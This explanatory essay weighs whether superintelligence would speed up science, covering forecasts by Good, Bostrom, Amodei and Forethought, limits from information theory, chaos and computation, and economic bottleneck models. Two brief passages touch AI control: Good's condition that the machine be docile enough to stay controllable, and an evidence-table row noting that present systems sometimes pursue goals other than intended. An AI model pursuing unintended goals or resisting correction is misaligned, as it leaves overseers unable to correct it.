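# Superintelligence as a scientific accelerator: what very capable AI could do for physical theory, biology and global risks

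## The claim that superintelligence would speed up science

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every intellectual field, including research. No such system exists yet. For more than sixty years, mathematicians, philosophers and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have argued that one would transform science and solve within a few years problems that people have failed to solve for decades. The usual examples are a unified physical theory (one consistent account of all known forces and particles, including gravity), computer models that predict how a living cell responds to a drug, and ways to reduce global risks such as pandemics and climate change. Many scientists doubt the claim, mainly because research involves much besides thinking. Cells take time to grow, particle accelerators take decades to plan and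 build, and regulators and patients must accept a new treatment before it can help anyone.

### Two definitions

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, with scientific creativity as the first example. Most writers on the subject still follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. It excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which is good at only one thing. It also excludes the worldwide community of scientists, which achieves things no individual could but is too loosely connected to count as a single intellect, and is worse than one person at many things, such as holding a conversation. A million AI systems that each did research as well as a good scientist might therefore speed science up a great deal without amounting to a superintelligence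 in Bostrom's sense, and some of the best-known forecasts depend on little more than that.

Scientific acceleration is a rise in the rate at which people gain correct and useful knowledge, not in the number of papers they write. If AI let every laboratory write ten times as many papers, but the share that were sound and useful fell by a factor of ten, science would gain nothing and readers would lose a good deal of time.

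### From Good to Amodei

Histories of the idea usually begin in 1965 with the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. He had made the argument about science three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He supposed that the hard part would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton only slightly more again. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, with progress far faster than any science had ever seen and giant strides in medicine every month. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He admitted that machines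 might instead stop improving and remain very useful stores of information with little originality. An editor of the volume objected that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway. The objection still holds, although the editor's example, psychical research, is dated.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the version of the claim that people quote. It defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under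 control.

Bostrom argued that if a superintelligence is better at science than any human, and possibly better than all humans together, its arrival would speed up progress in every other field. He thought it would quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee, including ways to eliminate ageing and disease. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) presented the wider argument, including the dangers, to general readers. At the decisive step in the 2003 paper, however, he moves from superior thinking to rapid technological progress without asking how long the experiments in between would take.

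*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the possible effects of "powerful AI". He defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, he expects biology and medicine to make the progress that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100. He reasons that major discoveries, perhaps one a year and usually new tools for measuring or altering living things, drive more than half of all progress in biology. A very small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that talent is scarce and that far more of it could raise the rate of discovery tenfold. He does not predict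 a hundredfold increase because experiments take time and many must be done in sequence, and he lists factors that limit even very great intelligence. Amodei calls all of this guesswork. His company sells AI, and he notes that such companies can sound like propagandists.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published five months later by the research organisation Forethought, makes a broader forecast. It argues that AI able to replace human researchers would more likely than not bring a century of technological progress in a decade. To convey the speed, the paper describes the years from 1925 to 2025 as if events had happened ten times faster. People would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929, and the first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The forecast is based on a calculation of how fast AI research effort is growing.

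Forethought and Amodei both forecast roughly tenfold faster progress, but Amodei's forecast is for biology, while Forethought's century of progress is an average over all fields. Forethought's paper says that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy subjects could deliver that century even if medicine and high-energy particle physics made no progress, in which case Amodei's forecast would be false. AI successes in mathematics are therefore better evidence for Forethought's forecast than for Amodei's.

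### Which parts of research are thinking

A research project, much simplified, has six steps. Someone chooses a question, forms a hypothesis, works out what would follow if it were true, gets data, checks the result and applies it.

Forming a hypothesis and deriving its consequences involve almost nothing but thinking and calculation. Choosing a question also takes thinking, but it depends on what people care about and will pay for as well. Getting data is mostly physical, because a culture has to grow and a patient has to live through the years that a trial measures. Checking differs between subjects. A computer program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but checking a claim about a drug requires fresh data. Applying a result requires factories, licences, money and consent.

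The physical steps of research also involve thinking, and one well-designed experiment can spare a laboratory ten bad ones. Biologists have often objected that AI may analyse data better but cannot produce more of it or improve its quality. Amodei answers that this misunderstands his idea, which is a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs robots or people to carry them out, and invents new methods of measurement. His reply is fair but limited, because such a system would make the physical steps fewer and better, but each would still take time.

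That duration matters because of the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the others become. If thinking takes up half of a ten-year project, an AI that did all of it instantly would cut the project to five years, and greater intelligence could shorten it further only by changing the physical work. The economics blog Noahpinion argues that AI will all but eliminate the theory bottleneck, or at least shorten the turnaround between experiment and theory by a factor of ten. The time saved would vary widely, even among the blog's own examples. James Watson and Francis Crick needed about a year to work out the shape of DNA once they had the data, so a tenfold gain would have saved less than a year. Quantum theory took decades to reach its modern form after Max Planck's first hypothesis, so the possible saving looks much larger, though physicists spent part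 of that time waiting for new experiments.

### What holds up the hard problems

How much a superintelligence could contribute to a long-standing problem depends largely on why the problem persists. Most persist because at least one of these is missing: reasoning, data, a feasible computation, or agreement and deployment.

Missing reasoning means that the facts are available but nobody has put them together. Amodei's example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which derives from part of the bacterial immune system. He says biologists had known about that part since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could serve as a general editing tool. For much of that time, however, a crucial fact was also missing. Biologists noticed CRISPR's odd repeated sequences in 1987, but an experiment first showed that they protect bacteria against viruses in 2007. A cleverer researcher might still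 have thought of the experiment sooner. Unproved conjectures in pure mathematics fit the description better, since proving them requires no laboratory results.

Particle physicists have proposed a wide range of theories, but accelerators supply too few measurements to choose among them. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that several incompatible theories fit the available data. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

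In other cases scientists have the right equations but cannot solve them because the computation is too large. Physicists have known since 1926 which equation governs the electrons in a molecule. Yet an exact description of *n* quantum particles, each with only two possible states, can take 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers. For 300 particles, that is more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. A superintelligence may find ways to avoid such computations. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from known structures and succeeded where decades of physical modelling had not. No such shortcut is known for chaotic systems, such as three bodies that attract one another by gravity. Small errors in their starting positions grow so quickly that, in Amodei's judgement, even an extremely powerful AI could in general predict them only marginally further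 ahead than people can today.

Nuclear power shows how a lack of agreement and deployment can limit a technology. Engineers have generated electricity from fission since the 1950s. Amodei counts it among the technologies that work well but have had far less effect than they might, because of regulation or misplaced fears. People disagree partly about whether the fears are misplaced. A superintelligence could estimate the risk of an accident more accurately, but a town would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

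For most problems, the main obstacle changes over time. Gene editing first needed an insight and now needs clinical trials and approvals. Over longer periods, intelligence can also ease constraints other than a lack of insight, for instance by designing an instrument to collect missing data. Roughly, a unified physical theory lacks data and perhaps an idea, models of living cells lack data and require enormous computations, and global risks persist largely because people have not agreed to act or have not acted at the necessary scale.

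### AI in late 2026

The strongest systems available at the end of November 2026 were weeks old. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon a day later, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Such systems already contribute to research. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had stood since 2008. OpenAI says that 35 of 322 laboratory-made proteins designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their targets, according to *OpenAI protein designs cross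 a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026). But the systems' abilities are uneven. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked current models on 206 tasks from eleven domains, including biology and materials science, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Noahpinion, though optimistic, concedes that progress on open-ended conceptual research may be slower than elsewhere. A superintelligence would have to surpass the best people in almost every field, and no current system does. Earlier in 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "powerful AI", his less demanding standard, could arrive within one or two years or much later.

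All the evidence so far comes from systems weaker than a superintelligence. A superintelligence could presumably do whatever present AI can do, but present AI's failures may reflect only the limits of today's models. Some failures have causes outside the AI, though, and a superintelligence would face those too. If a trial took four years because doctors had to observe patients for that long, a superintelligence would face the same wait unless it found something quicker to measure that predicts the outcome equally well.

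The available evidence is of very different kinds, and each has a blind spot of its own.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open about a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical arguments | Some limits hold for any intelligence, however great. | How near to those limits would a real system come? |
| Economic models | Given stated assumptions, a certain amount of AI effort yields a certain amount of progress. | Do the assumptions hold far outside past experience? |
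| Machine-checked proofs and closed tests | A system found a correct answer where no new data were necessary. | Would it do as well where experiments are necessary? |
| Case reports | AI contributed to a particular piece of research. | How often does it fail, given that people seldom publish failures? |
| Blind tests, on cases whose answers neither the model nor its makers have seen | A model predicts new cases with a measured accuracy. | Would still better predictions lead to understanding or to a treatment? |
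| Laboratory and clinical trials | A prediction holds, or does not, in cells, animals or patients. | Could a more capable system manage with fewer or shorter trials? |
| Estimates and field results on global risks | A tool had a measured effect in one place, or could have one elsewhere under given assumptions. | Would governments and companies act on better advice? |
| Publication data, surveys and forecasts | Scientific output has changed by some amount, and informed people expect certain things. | What happens beyond human ability, where nobody has any experience? |
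| Arguments and incidents concerning AI behaviour | Present systems sometimes pursue something other than what people wanted. | Would a superintelligence do the same, and could people correct it? |

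## Theoretical arguments: how far thinking can replace experiment

Mathematics limits what any intelligence can learn from a given set of observations, and people can study those limits before a superintelligence exists. The best-known argument that they lie far above human performance is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In its world, the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in what looks like a binary message. It lasts a month and a half, and scientists arrange its 4,194,304 bits into a grid of 512 by 256 cells. After years of work, their two leading explanations are that the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space or that a simple computational rule generated it cell by cell. A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first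 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional explanation. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would come up with general relativity (Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time) as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher.

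### How much an observation can reveal

An observation with *n* equally likely outcomes yields at most log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) bits of information. A yes-or-no question yields at most one bit, and an instrument with a thousand equally likely readings yields about ten. As Yudkowsky himself notes, nobody can expect one more bit to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. Picking one hypothesis out of a million therefore takes at least 20 yes-or-no observations, and 20 are enough if each one splits the remaining hypotheses evenly. The case for replacing experiment with thought looks so strong because this number is so small.

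Suppose an astronomer who knows nothing about gravity suspects that the length of a planet's year depends on some power of its distance from the Sun. She writes *T* = *r*<sup>*k*</sup>, with *T* in Earth years and *r* in multiples of the Earth's distance, and considers the 301 values of *k* from 0.00 to 3.00 in steps of 0.01. To choose among them she needs log<sub>2</sub>(301), or about 8.2, bits of information. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so these values give it a year of between 1 and 141 Earth years, and neighbouring values give results about 1.6 per cent apart. She measures Jupiter's year as 11.86 Earth years, accurate to half a per cent, and only *k* = 1.50 fits. For Saturn, at 9.54 times the Earth's distance, this law predicts a year of 29.5 Earth years, which matches observation. Johannes Kepler published the same law in 1619 after many years of work.

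The astronomer's result depended heavily on her list, however, which contained only simple powers. Infinitely many more complicated formulas pass through the same two points, so she needs to rank formulas by simplicity as well as fit. The standard formal way to do this is Solomonoff induction, which Yudkowsky takes as the upper limit on what anyone could extract from data. It treats every hypothesis as a computer program and gives a program of *L* bits an initial weight proportional to 2<sup>−*L*</sup>. Each observation then multiplies that weight by the probability the program had assigned to that observation. A law that takes 30 more bits to write down than its rival starts about a billion times less probable, and catches up only if it assigns the observed data a probability about a billion times higher. No real machine can carry out the full procedure, because it would have to run every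 possible program, including those that never stop.

### When two laws predict the same data

Now suppose a camera in a closed room films an apple as it drops. Perhaps the room stands on the Earth and the Earth attracts the apple. Perhaps it is inside a rocket that accelerates upwards at 9.8 metres per second per second. Either way the apple falls 4.9 centimetres in the first tenth of a second, 19.6 in two tenths and 44.1 in three. The rule for updating is

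odds after the observation = odds before × (probability of the data under the first law ÷ probability of the data under the second).

The fraction equals 1 for every frame, so even a million frames don't change the odds. Thinking harder may improve the initial odds, for instance by showing that one law is simpler than it looked, but it cannot supply the missing evidence.

Reasoning can show where to look for evidence that would decide between two explanations. On Earth, gravity weakens by about three parts in ten million with each metre of height, whereas the apparent pull in a short accelerating rocket hardly varies. A good enough instrument would detect the difference, but until someone builds it, both explanations remain possible. According to Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), quantum gravity is in this position, with several candidate theories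 and no experiment to choose between them. If two theories predicted the same result for every possible observation, no instrument would help, and many physicists would call them the same theory in different notation.

Such a tie can itself be a clue. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) retells how Einstein realised in 1907 that acceleration mimics gravity. Einstein later called this his happiest thought, and it became a foundation of general relativity.

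### What a falling apple shows

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal disputes Yudkowsky's claim. He grants that the first images would rule out a vast number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, an AI could infer that it is a solid, three-dimensional object, because the middle of the red patch moves further than its edges, and details vanish on one side while new ones appear on the other. But later frames quickly become less informative, and once twenty have shown a constant acceleration, the twenty-first adds almost nothing.

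The film also contains no sign that masses attract each other. Two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton. If no other force acted, each would move little more than a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip that does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a specially built balance and a draught-proof enclosure to measure the attraction in a laboratory.

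If an AI still considered the idea that masses attract each other, it would have to assume an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. An accelerating spaceship, or ground that pulls everything down with a constant force, would explain the film more simply. titotal reveals that the apple and the grass in his post are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory of gravity.

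Three video frames of a falling apple are too few to test a law of constant acceleration. The law has three adjustable numbers (the apple's starting height, its starting speed and the acceleration), so it can fit any three heights, and only a fourth frame could contradict it. That frame still could not show whether Newton or Einstein was right. Their predictions for the apple differ by at most about one part in a billion, or roughly a nanometre in a fall of one metre, while a single pixel covers perhaps a millimetre.

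titotal and Yudkowsky are partly defending different claims. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that three frames would make Newtonian gravity probable, and that one frame of the apple and one of a blade of grass would give Einstein's theory a decent chance. Yudkowsky claims only that the AI would be considering Einstein's theory as a hypothesis. That claim requires three premises: the equations must be short when written as a program, the AI must search through short programs systematically, and it must have the computing power to do so. The claim barely depends on the video. Bernhard Riemann worked out curved geometries some sixty years before Einstein used them, and an AI that listed theories in order of length would reach general relativity without any video.

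titotal needs the premises that the film is the only data and that to deduce a law means to have good grounds for preferring it to its rivals. Given those, he is right. He also concedes that no real AI would be so short of information, and that one with all the observations people have made could have worked out the laws of physics much faster than they did. The practical question is how many open problems the existing data already settle.

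### Machines that learned from orbits

Experiments with small neural networks show that what a learner infers from data depends heavily on the assumptions it starts with. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, on simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. The researchers then gave it a small set of examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the rest. Its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. They connect this result with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method beats another on average if any rule at all could have produced the data. A learner can do well from little data only if its starting assumptions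 fit the world.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, fixed the failure with three simple assumptions. They represented positions as continuous numbers instead of 7,000 unrelated bins, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and limited how many past positions the network could use. With a long history the network fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler had, but with only the latest positions it computed forces, as Newton had. Both descriptions predict the same orbit, so the researchers' assumptions determined which one the network learned. They chose those assumptions already knowing the right answer, which nobody can do for an undiscovered law. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, point out that the deepest changes in physics have often begun where data were sparse or misunderstood, while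 the most visible successes of AI have come where data were plentiful.

Plentiful data do not guarantee success either. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, tested AI agents in five invented virtual worlds, each with about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth. The agents could experiment for up to 24 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world in the best of three attempts. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither GPT-5.5 nor Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three of the five. Experiments there were quick and every relevant quantity was observable, so the models lacked skill in choosing and interpreting experiments. A more intelligent system could do better at both, and stronger models have come out since the test in June.

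### Trading experiments for thought

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, addresses the objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. It accepts that experiments would still slow down even a very fast thinker, but argues that better thinking can reduce the number of experiments and the time they take. A good reasoner may notice that old data already contain the answer, find a quicker test, combine several tests in one, or build a device that works whichever of the reasoner's ten best guesses is true.

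A superintelligence may also run many cheap, unreliable tests at once. If each test is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority verdict of 21 tests is right about 97 per cent of the time. This improvement depends heavily on the errors being independent. If all 21 tests use the same unrepresentative strain of mouse, for example, they share errors that repetition does not remove.

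The supplement cites the Human Genome Project, which was expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. Improved methods let it finish two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the genome mapped in the final two years. The project shows that people can remove a bottleneck as they work, but it still took 13 years.

Einstein is the supplement's main example. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). General relativity gave that figure with nothing adjusted to fit. Physicists still wanted a test on new data, and got one when British astronomers measured the bending of starlight during the solar eclipse of May 1919. According to the supplement, the delay before this test made no important difference because Mercury had already shown that the theory was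 right. Einstein completed his equations in November 1915, so the delay was three and a half years, not the eight given in the supplement. Eight years fits only an earlier calculation, from 1911, which gave half the correct bending.

Sources disagree about whether Mercury should have been enough. Science 2.0 maintains that predicting a new result carries a different weight from explaining a known one. The supplement calls this distinction a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias, and the date of an observation indeed makes no difference in the updating rule above. But Einstein knew by 1915 that his previous theory failed to account for Mercury's orbit, so Mercury had helped him choose the theory that it then confirmed. A perfect reasoner could allow for that, but human scientists find it difficult, and with new data they don't have to. However, according to Discover's *Testing the Limit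 of Einstein's Theories*, historians have shown that the 1919 eclipse measurements were equivocal at best, and Mercury remained the only unequivocal confirmation in Einstein's lifetime.

The history of general relativity supports both sides. Before 1915 many astronomers explained Mercury's orbit by an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. This was reasonable, because an unexplained motion of Uranus had led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that an AI that only looked for the shortest description of the data might have kept Newton's theory and added such a planet. On the other hand, better thinking would have saved Einstein two years. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about weak gravitational fields, which they could have corrected without new measurements.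 Zahavy thinks that current AI could find such an error but could not supply the physical ideas from which Einstein started. His second claim is about today's language models, and a superintelligence would by definition be at least as good as Einstein at coming up with such ideas.

### Chaos

Even with the right laws and a great deal of data, some predictions fail. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If *δ* is the initial error, *Δ* the largest error that still leaves a forecast useful and *τ* the time in which errors double, the forecast lasts for

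*t* = *τ* log<sub>2</sub>(*Δ*/*δ*).

If the error in forecasting a chaotic system doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by about twenty days, since a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Measurements a million times more precise extend it by about forty. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, conclude that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence. Quantum mechanics rules out perfect precision, so the error never starts at zero. In pinball, according to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each collision, so an initial error the width of an atom would reach a centimetre after about a dozen collisions.

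In the formula above, better measurements always extend the forecast, though with diminishing returns. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made the stronger claim that, for a fluid such as the atmosphere, forecasts could have a finite time limit however precise the measurements. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones, so each finer layer of measurement adds less time than the one before. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as large evolves in about 0.63 of the time. If errors need five days to spread from the second-largest weather systems to the largest, and each step below takes 0.63 times as long as the one above it, errors in even infinitely small eddies would reach the largest systems in 5/(1 − 0.63), or about thirteen and a half days, and better measurements could not extend the forecast beyond that. The result depends on how energy is distributed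 among eddies of different sizes, and mathematicians have not proved it for the full equations of fluid motion.

Chaos limits prediction more than it limits science or action. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its exact path is not, which is why a forecaster can say that July will be warmer than January. They add that in some systems even the statistics change unpredictably. People can also avoid needing the prediction. *You can't predict a game of pinball* observes that players often improve by keeping the ball away from the chaotic part of the table. An engineer with a superintelligent adviser could likewise choose designs that work regardless of how turbulence develops.

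### Systems without a short cut

Some systems are hard to predict even when people know the starting state exactly. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method finds its outcome with substantially less work than running it step by step. His examples are rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule gives each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. If the first row has a single black cell, a short formula gives the colour of any cell in the billionth row, so there is no need to work out the earlier rows. Rule 30 is hardly more complicated, but nobody has found a comparable formula for its middle column, and Wolfram believes none exists. If he is right, a superintelligence would also have to compute the rows step by step, though it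 might build a faster computer to do so.

For rule 30 this is a conjecture. Computer scientists have firmer evidence about other problems, but that evidence usually concerns exact answers to the hardest cases. For example, no known method quickly finds the shortest route through every set of cities, and most experts think none exists. Yet a fast method from 1976 guarantees a route at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest, provided that a direct trip between two cities is never longer than a detour. By 2006 a team had also found the shortest route through one set of 85,900 points.

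In 1998 computer scientists proved that finding the lowest-energy shape of a protein chain is as hard as the route problem, even in a much simplified model. The proof is consistent with AlphaFold's success with natural proteins, because it covers every conceivable chain, whereas evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably. For some problems, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another, guaranteeing even a rough answer is as hard as guaranteeing an exact one. Researchers usually have to look for a short cut in a particular system, such as a living cell, to find out whether one exists.

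## Economic models of research and its bottlenecks

Economists treat thinking as one of several inputs to research, and ask how much more knowledge people would gain if it became almost free. Amodei borrows this idea in his term "marginal returns to intelligence", the extra progress on a task that comes from more or better thinking when everything else stays fixed. He points out that an air force needs both planes and pilots, and that extra pilots hardly help once it has run out of planes.

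### Amodei's five limits

Amodei names five factors that could hold research back when intelligence is plentiful:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster for a clever experimenter, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- Good data may be lacking. Biologists have large amounts of data, but few measurements that separate one effect from the thousands of others going on at the same time.
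- Some systems are intrinsically complex. Human metabolism has so many interlocking reactions that biologists find it hard to isolate one of them, and harder still to change it precisely.
- People impose constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials, or simply their reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws set limits. Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer needs a minimum of energy to erase one bit.

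Amodei treats physical laws as the only absolute limit on what AI can do. He expects the other factors to limit it heavily at first, but expects AI to find ways around them over time. An AI might develop a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals, or help improve the clinical trial system. He thinks the key question is how fast this happens and in what order.

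He forecasts a tenfold speed-up in biology. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, but is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years. These views are compatible because many projects can run in parallel even if none can finish quickly.

### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing shows how much the slow steps matter. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that a faster machine helps only with the part of a job that it can speed up. If that part takes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, then for the whole job

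speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If a ten-year project consists of eight years of thinking and two of experiments, *p* is 0.8. Making thinking 1,000 times faster cuts the eight years to about three days, but the experiments still take two years, so the overall speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.0008), or about 5. Thinking that was only ten times faster would give a speed-up of 3.6, and even infinitely fast thinking would raise this only to 5.

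In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy applies Amdahl's law to whole fields. He guesses that AI could take over about 90 per cent of what slows pure mathematics, allowing a tenfold speed-up, but only about 30 per cent of what slows commercial aviation, allowing a 1.4-fold speed-up. The aviation share is lower because aircraft makers have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, satisfy regulators and replace fleets. He offers these shares as illustrations and has not measured them.

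Amodei's forecast of a tenfold speed-up looks demanding by this standard, because the steps that AI cannot speed up must take no more than a tenth of the original time. Clinical trials alone usually take more than a tenth of a drug's development time. For the forecast to hold, AI would also have to shorten the physical work. In the ten-year project, an AI that halved the time spent on experiments would raise the speed-up from about 5 to about 10. Duraisamy accepts that the shares could change in this way once AI passes some threshold.

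The law also applies to one project at a time. A field that ran ten times as many projects at once would get ten times as many results in the same time, but it would need the laboratories, instruments and staff to run them.

### Ideas from researchers and earlier ideas

To describe a whole field or economy, economists use a research production function, which relates new ideas to the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas. A common version, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995, is

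growth rate of *A* = *α* × *S*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>−*β*</sup>.

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort and *α* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is usually below one because researchers duplicate one another's work, which economists call stepping on toes. With a *λ* of 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times faster. The exponent *β* represents "fishing out", which happens because people find the easy ideas first. If *β* is 2.4, society needs about nine times the research effort after each doubling of technology to keep it growing at the same rate.

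*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) looked for this effect in data on industries, products and firms. Wherever they looked, they found research effort rising and its productivity falling sharply. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but sustaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of their study as in the early 1970s. They estimate that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years (quoted in Warsh, *The great productivity stagnation*). Growth has continued because countries kept adding researchers.

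Other economists explain the slowdown differently. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the US think tank EIG, reports work by the economist Teresa Fort and co-authors, who find that the returns to research and development have not fallen and that firms turn ideas into growth about as well as before. Instead, some trend common to all firms is slowing their growth. If so, many new ideas from AI might leave the cause of the slowdown in place. But both groups of economists measure ideas by their economic effects, so their results are only indirect evidence about science. A correct theory of quantum gravity, for example, might add nothing to their figures for decades.

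### How well thinking replaces experiments

The production function above has a single input, research effort, and does not separate thinking from laboratory work. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If thinking becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to experiments and laboratories respond by using 2 per cent more thinking per experiment, the elasticity is 2. If they hardly change the mix, it is close to zero. Inputs with an elasticity below one, such as planes and pilots, are called complements.

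Let *T* be the amount of thinking and *E* the amount of experiment, each equal to 1 today. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, their combined output is

*F* = 2/(1/*T* + 1/*E*).

If thinking triples while experiments stay the same, *F* rises from 1 to 1.5. With a thousand times the thinking it reaches 1.998, and with unlimited thinking it reaches 2, so more thinking alone could at most double the laboratory's output.

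The ceiling depends very strongly on the elasticity. The next table gives *F* for other values, again with equal weights and fixed experiments.

| Elasticity | 1,000 times the thinking | 10 million times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 15 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 128 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | 3,200 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 266 | 2.5 million | no ceiling |

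### Forethought's century in a decade

Forethought's forecast of a century of technological progress in ten years starts from the production function with one input. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* follows Bloom and colleagues in setting *λ* at 0.75 and *β* at 2.4, and assumes that without AI the number of researchers would keep growing by 4 per cent a year. Technology would then grow in the long run by *λ* × 4/*β*, or 1.25 per cent a year, which multiplies it by about 3.5 over a century.

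To fit a century of technological progress into a decade, technology must grow ten times as fast. Because extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, research effort must immediately rise to 10<sup>1/0.75</sup>, or about 21.5, times its original level. Ideas also get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, which multiplies it by a further 29 over the decade. By the end, research effort must be about 620 times its original level. A real increase would be gradual, and for that case Forethought's numerical check gives roughly a doubling every year, or about a thousandfold increase over the decade.

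Forethought's estimate of the supply of AI research effort begins when AI systems together can do as much research thinking as all human researchers. In its conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by then and AI does not speed up its own development. Each year, the software still becomes 2.5 times more efficient and the computing power available to run it doubles. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. (One passage of the paper gives ten-billion-fold for what appears to be the same scenario, which does not match fivefold annual growth.) In the production function, a ten-million-fold increase makes technology about 50 times better, which corresponds to more than 300 years of ordinary progress.

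The calculation so far treats research as if it consisted only of thinking. Forethought acknowledges that experiments, equipment and manual work will slow progress, so it raises the required increase from a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. That still leaves a thousandfold margin, but the extra factor of ten is a judgement that isn't based on any estimate of how well thinking can replace experiments.

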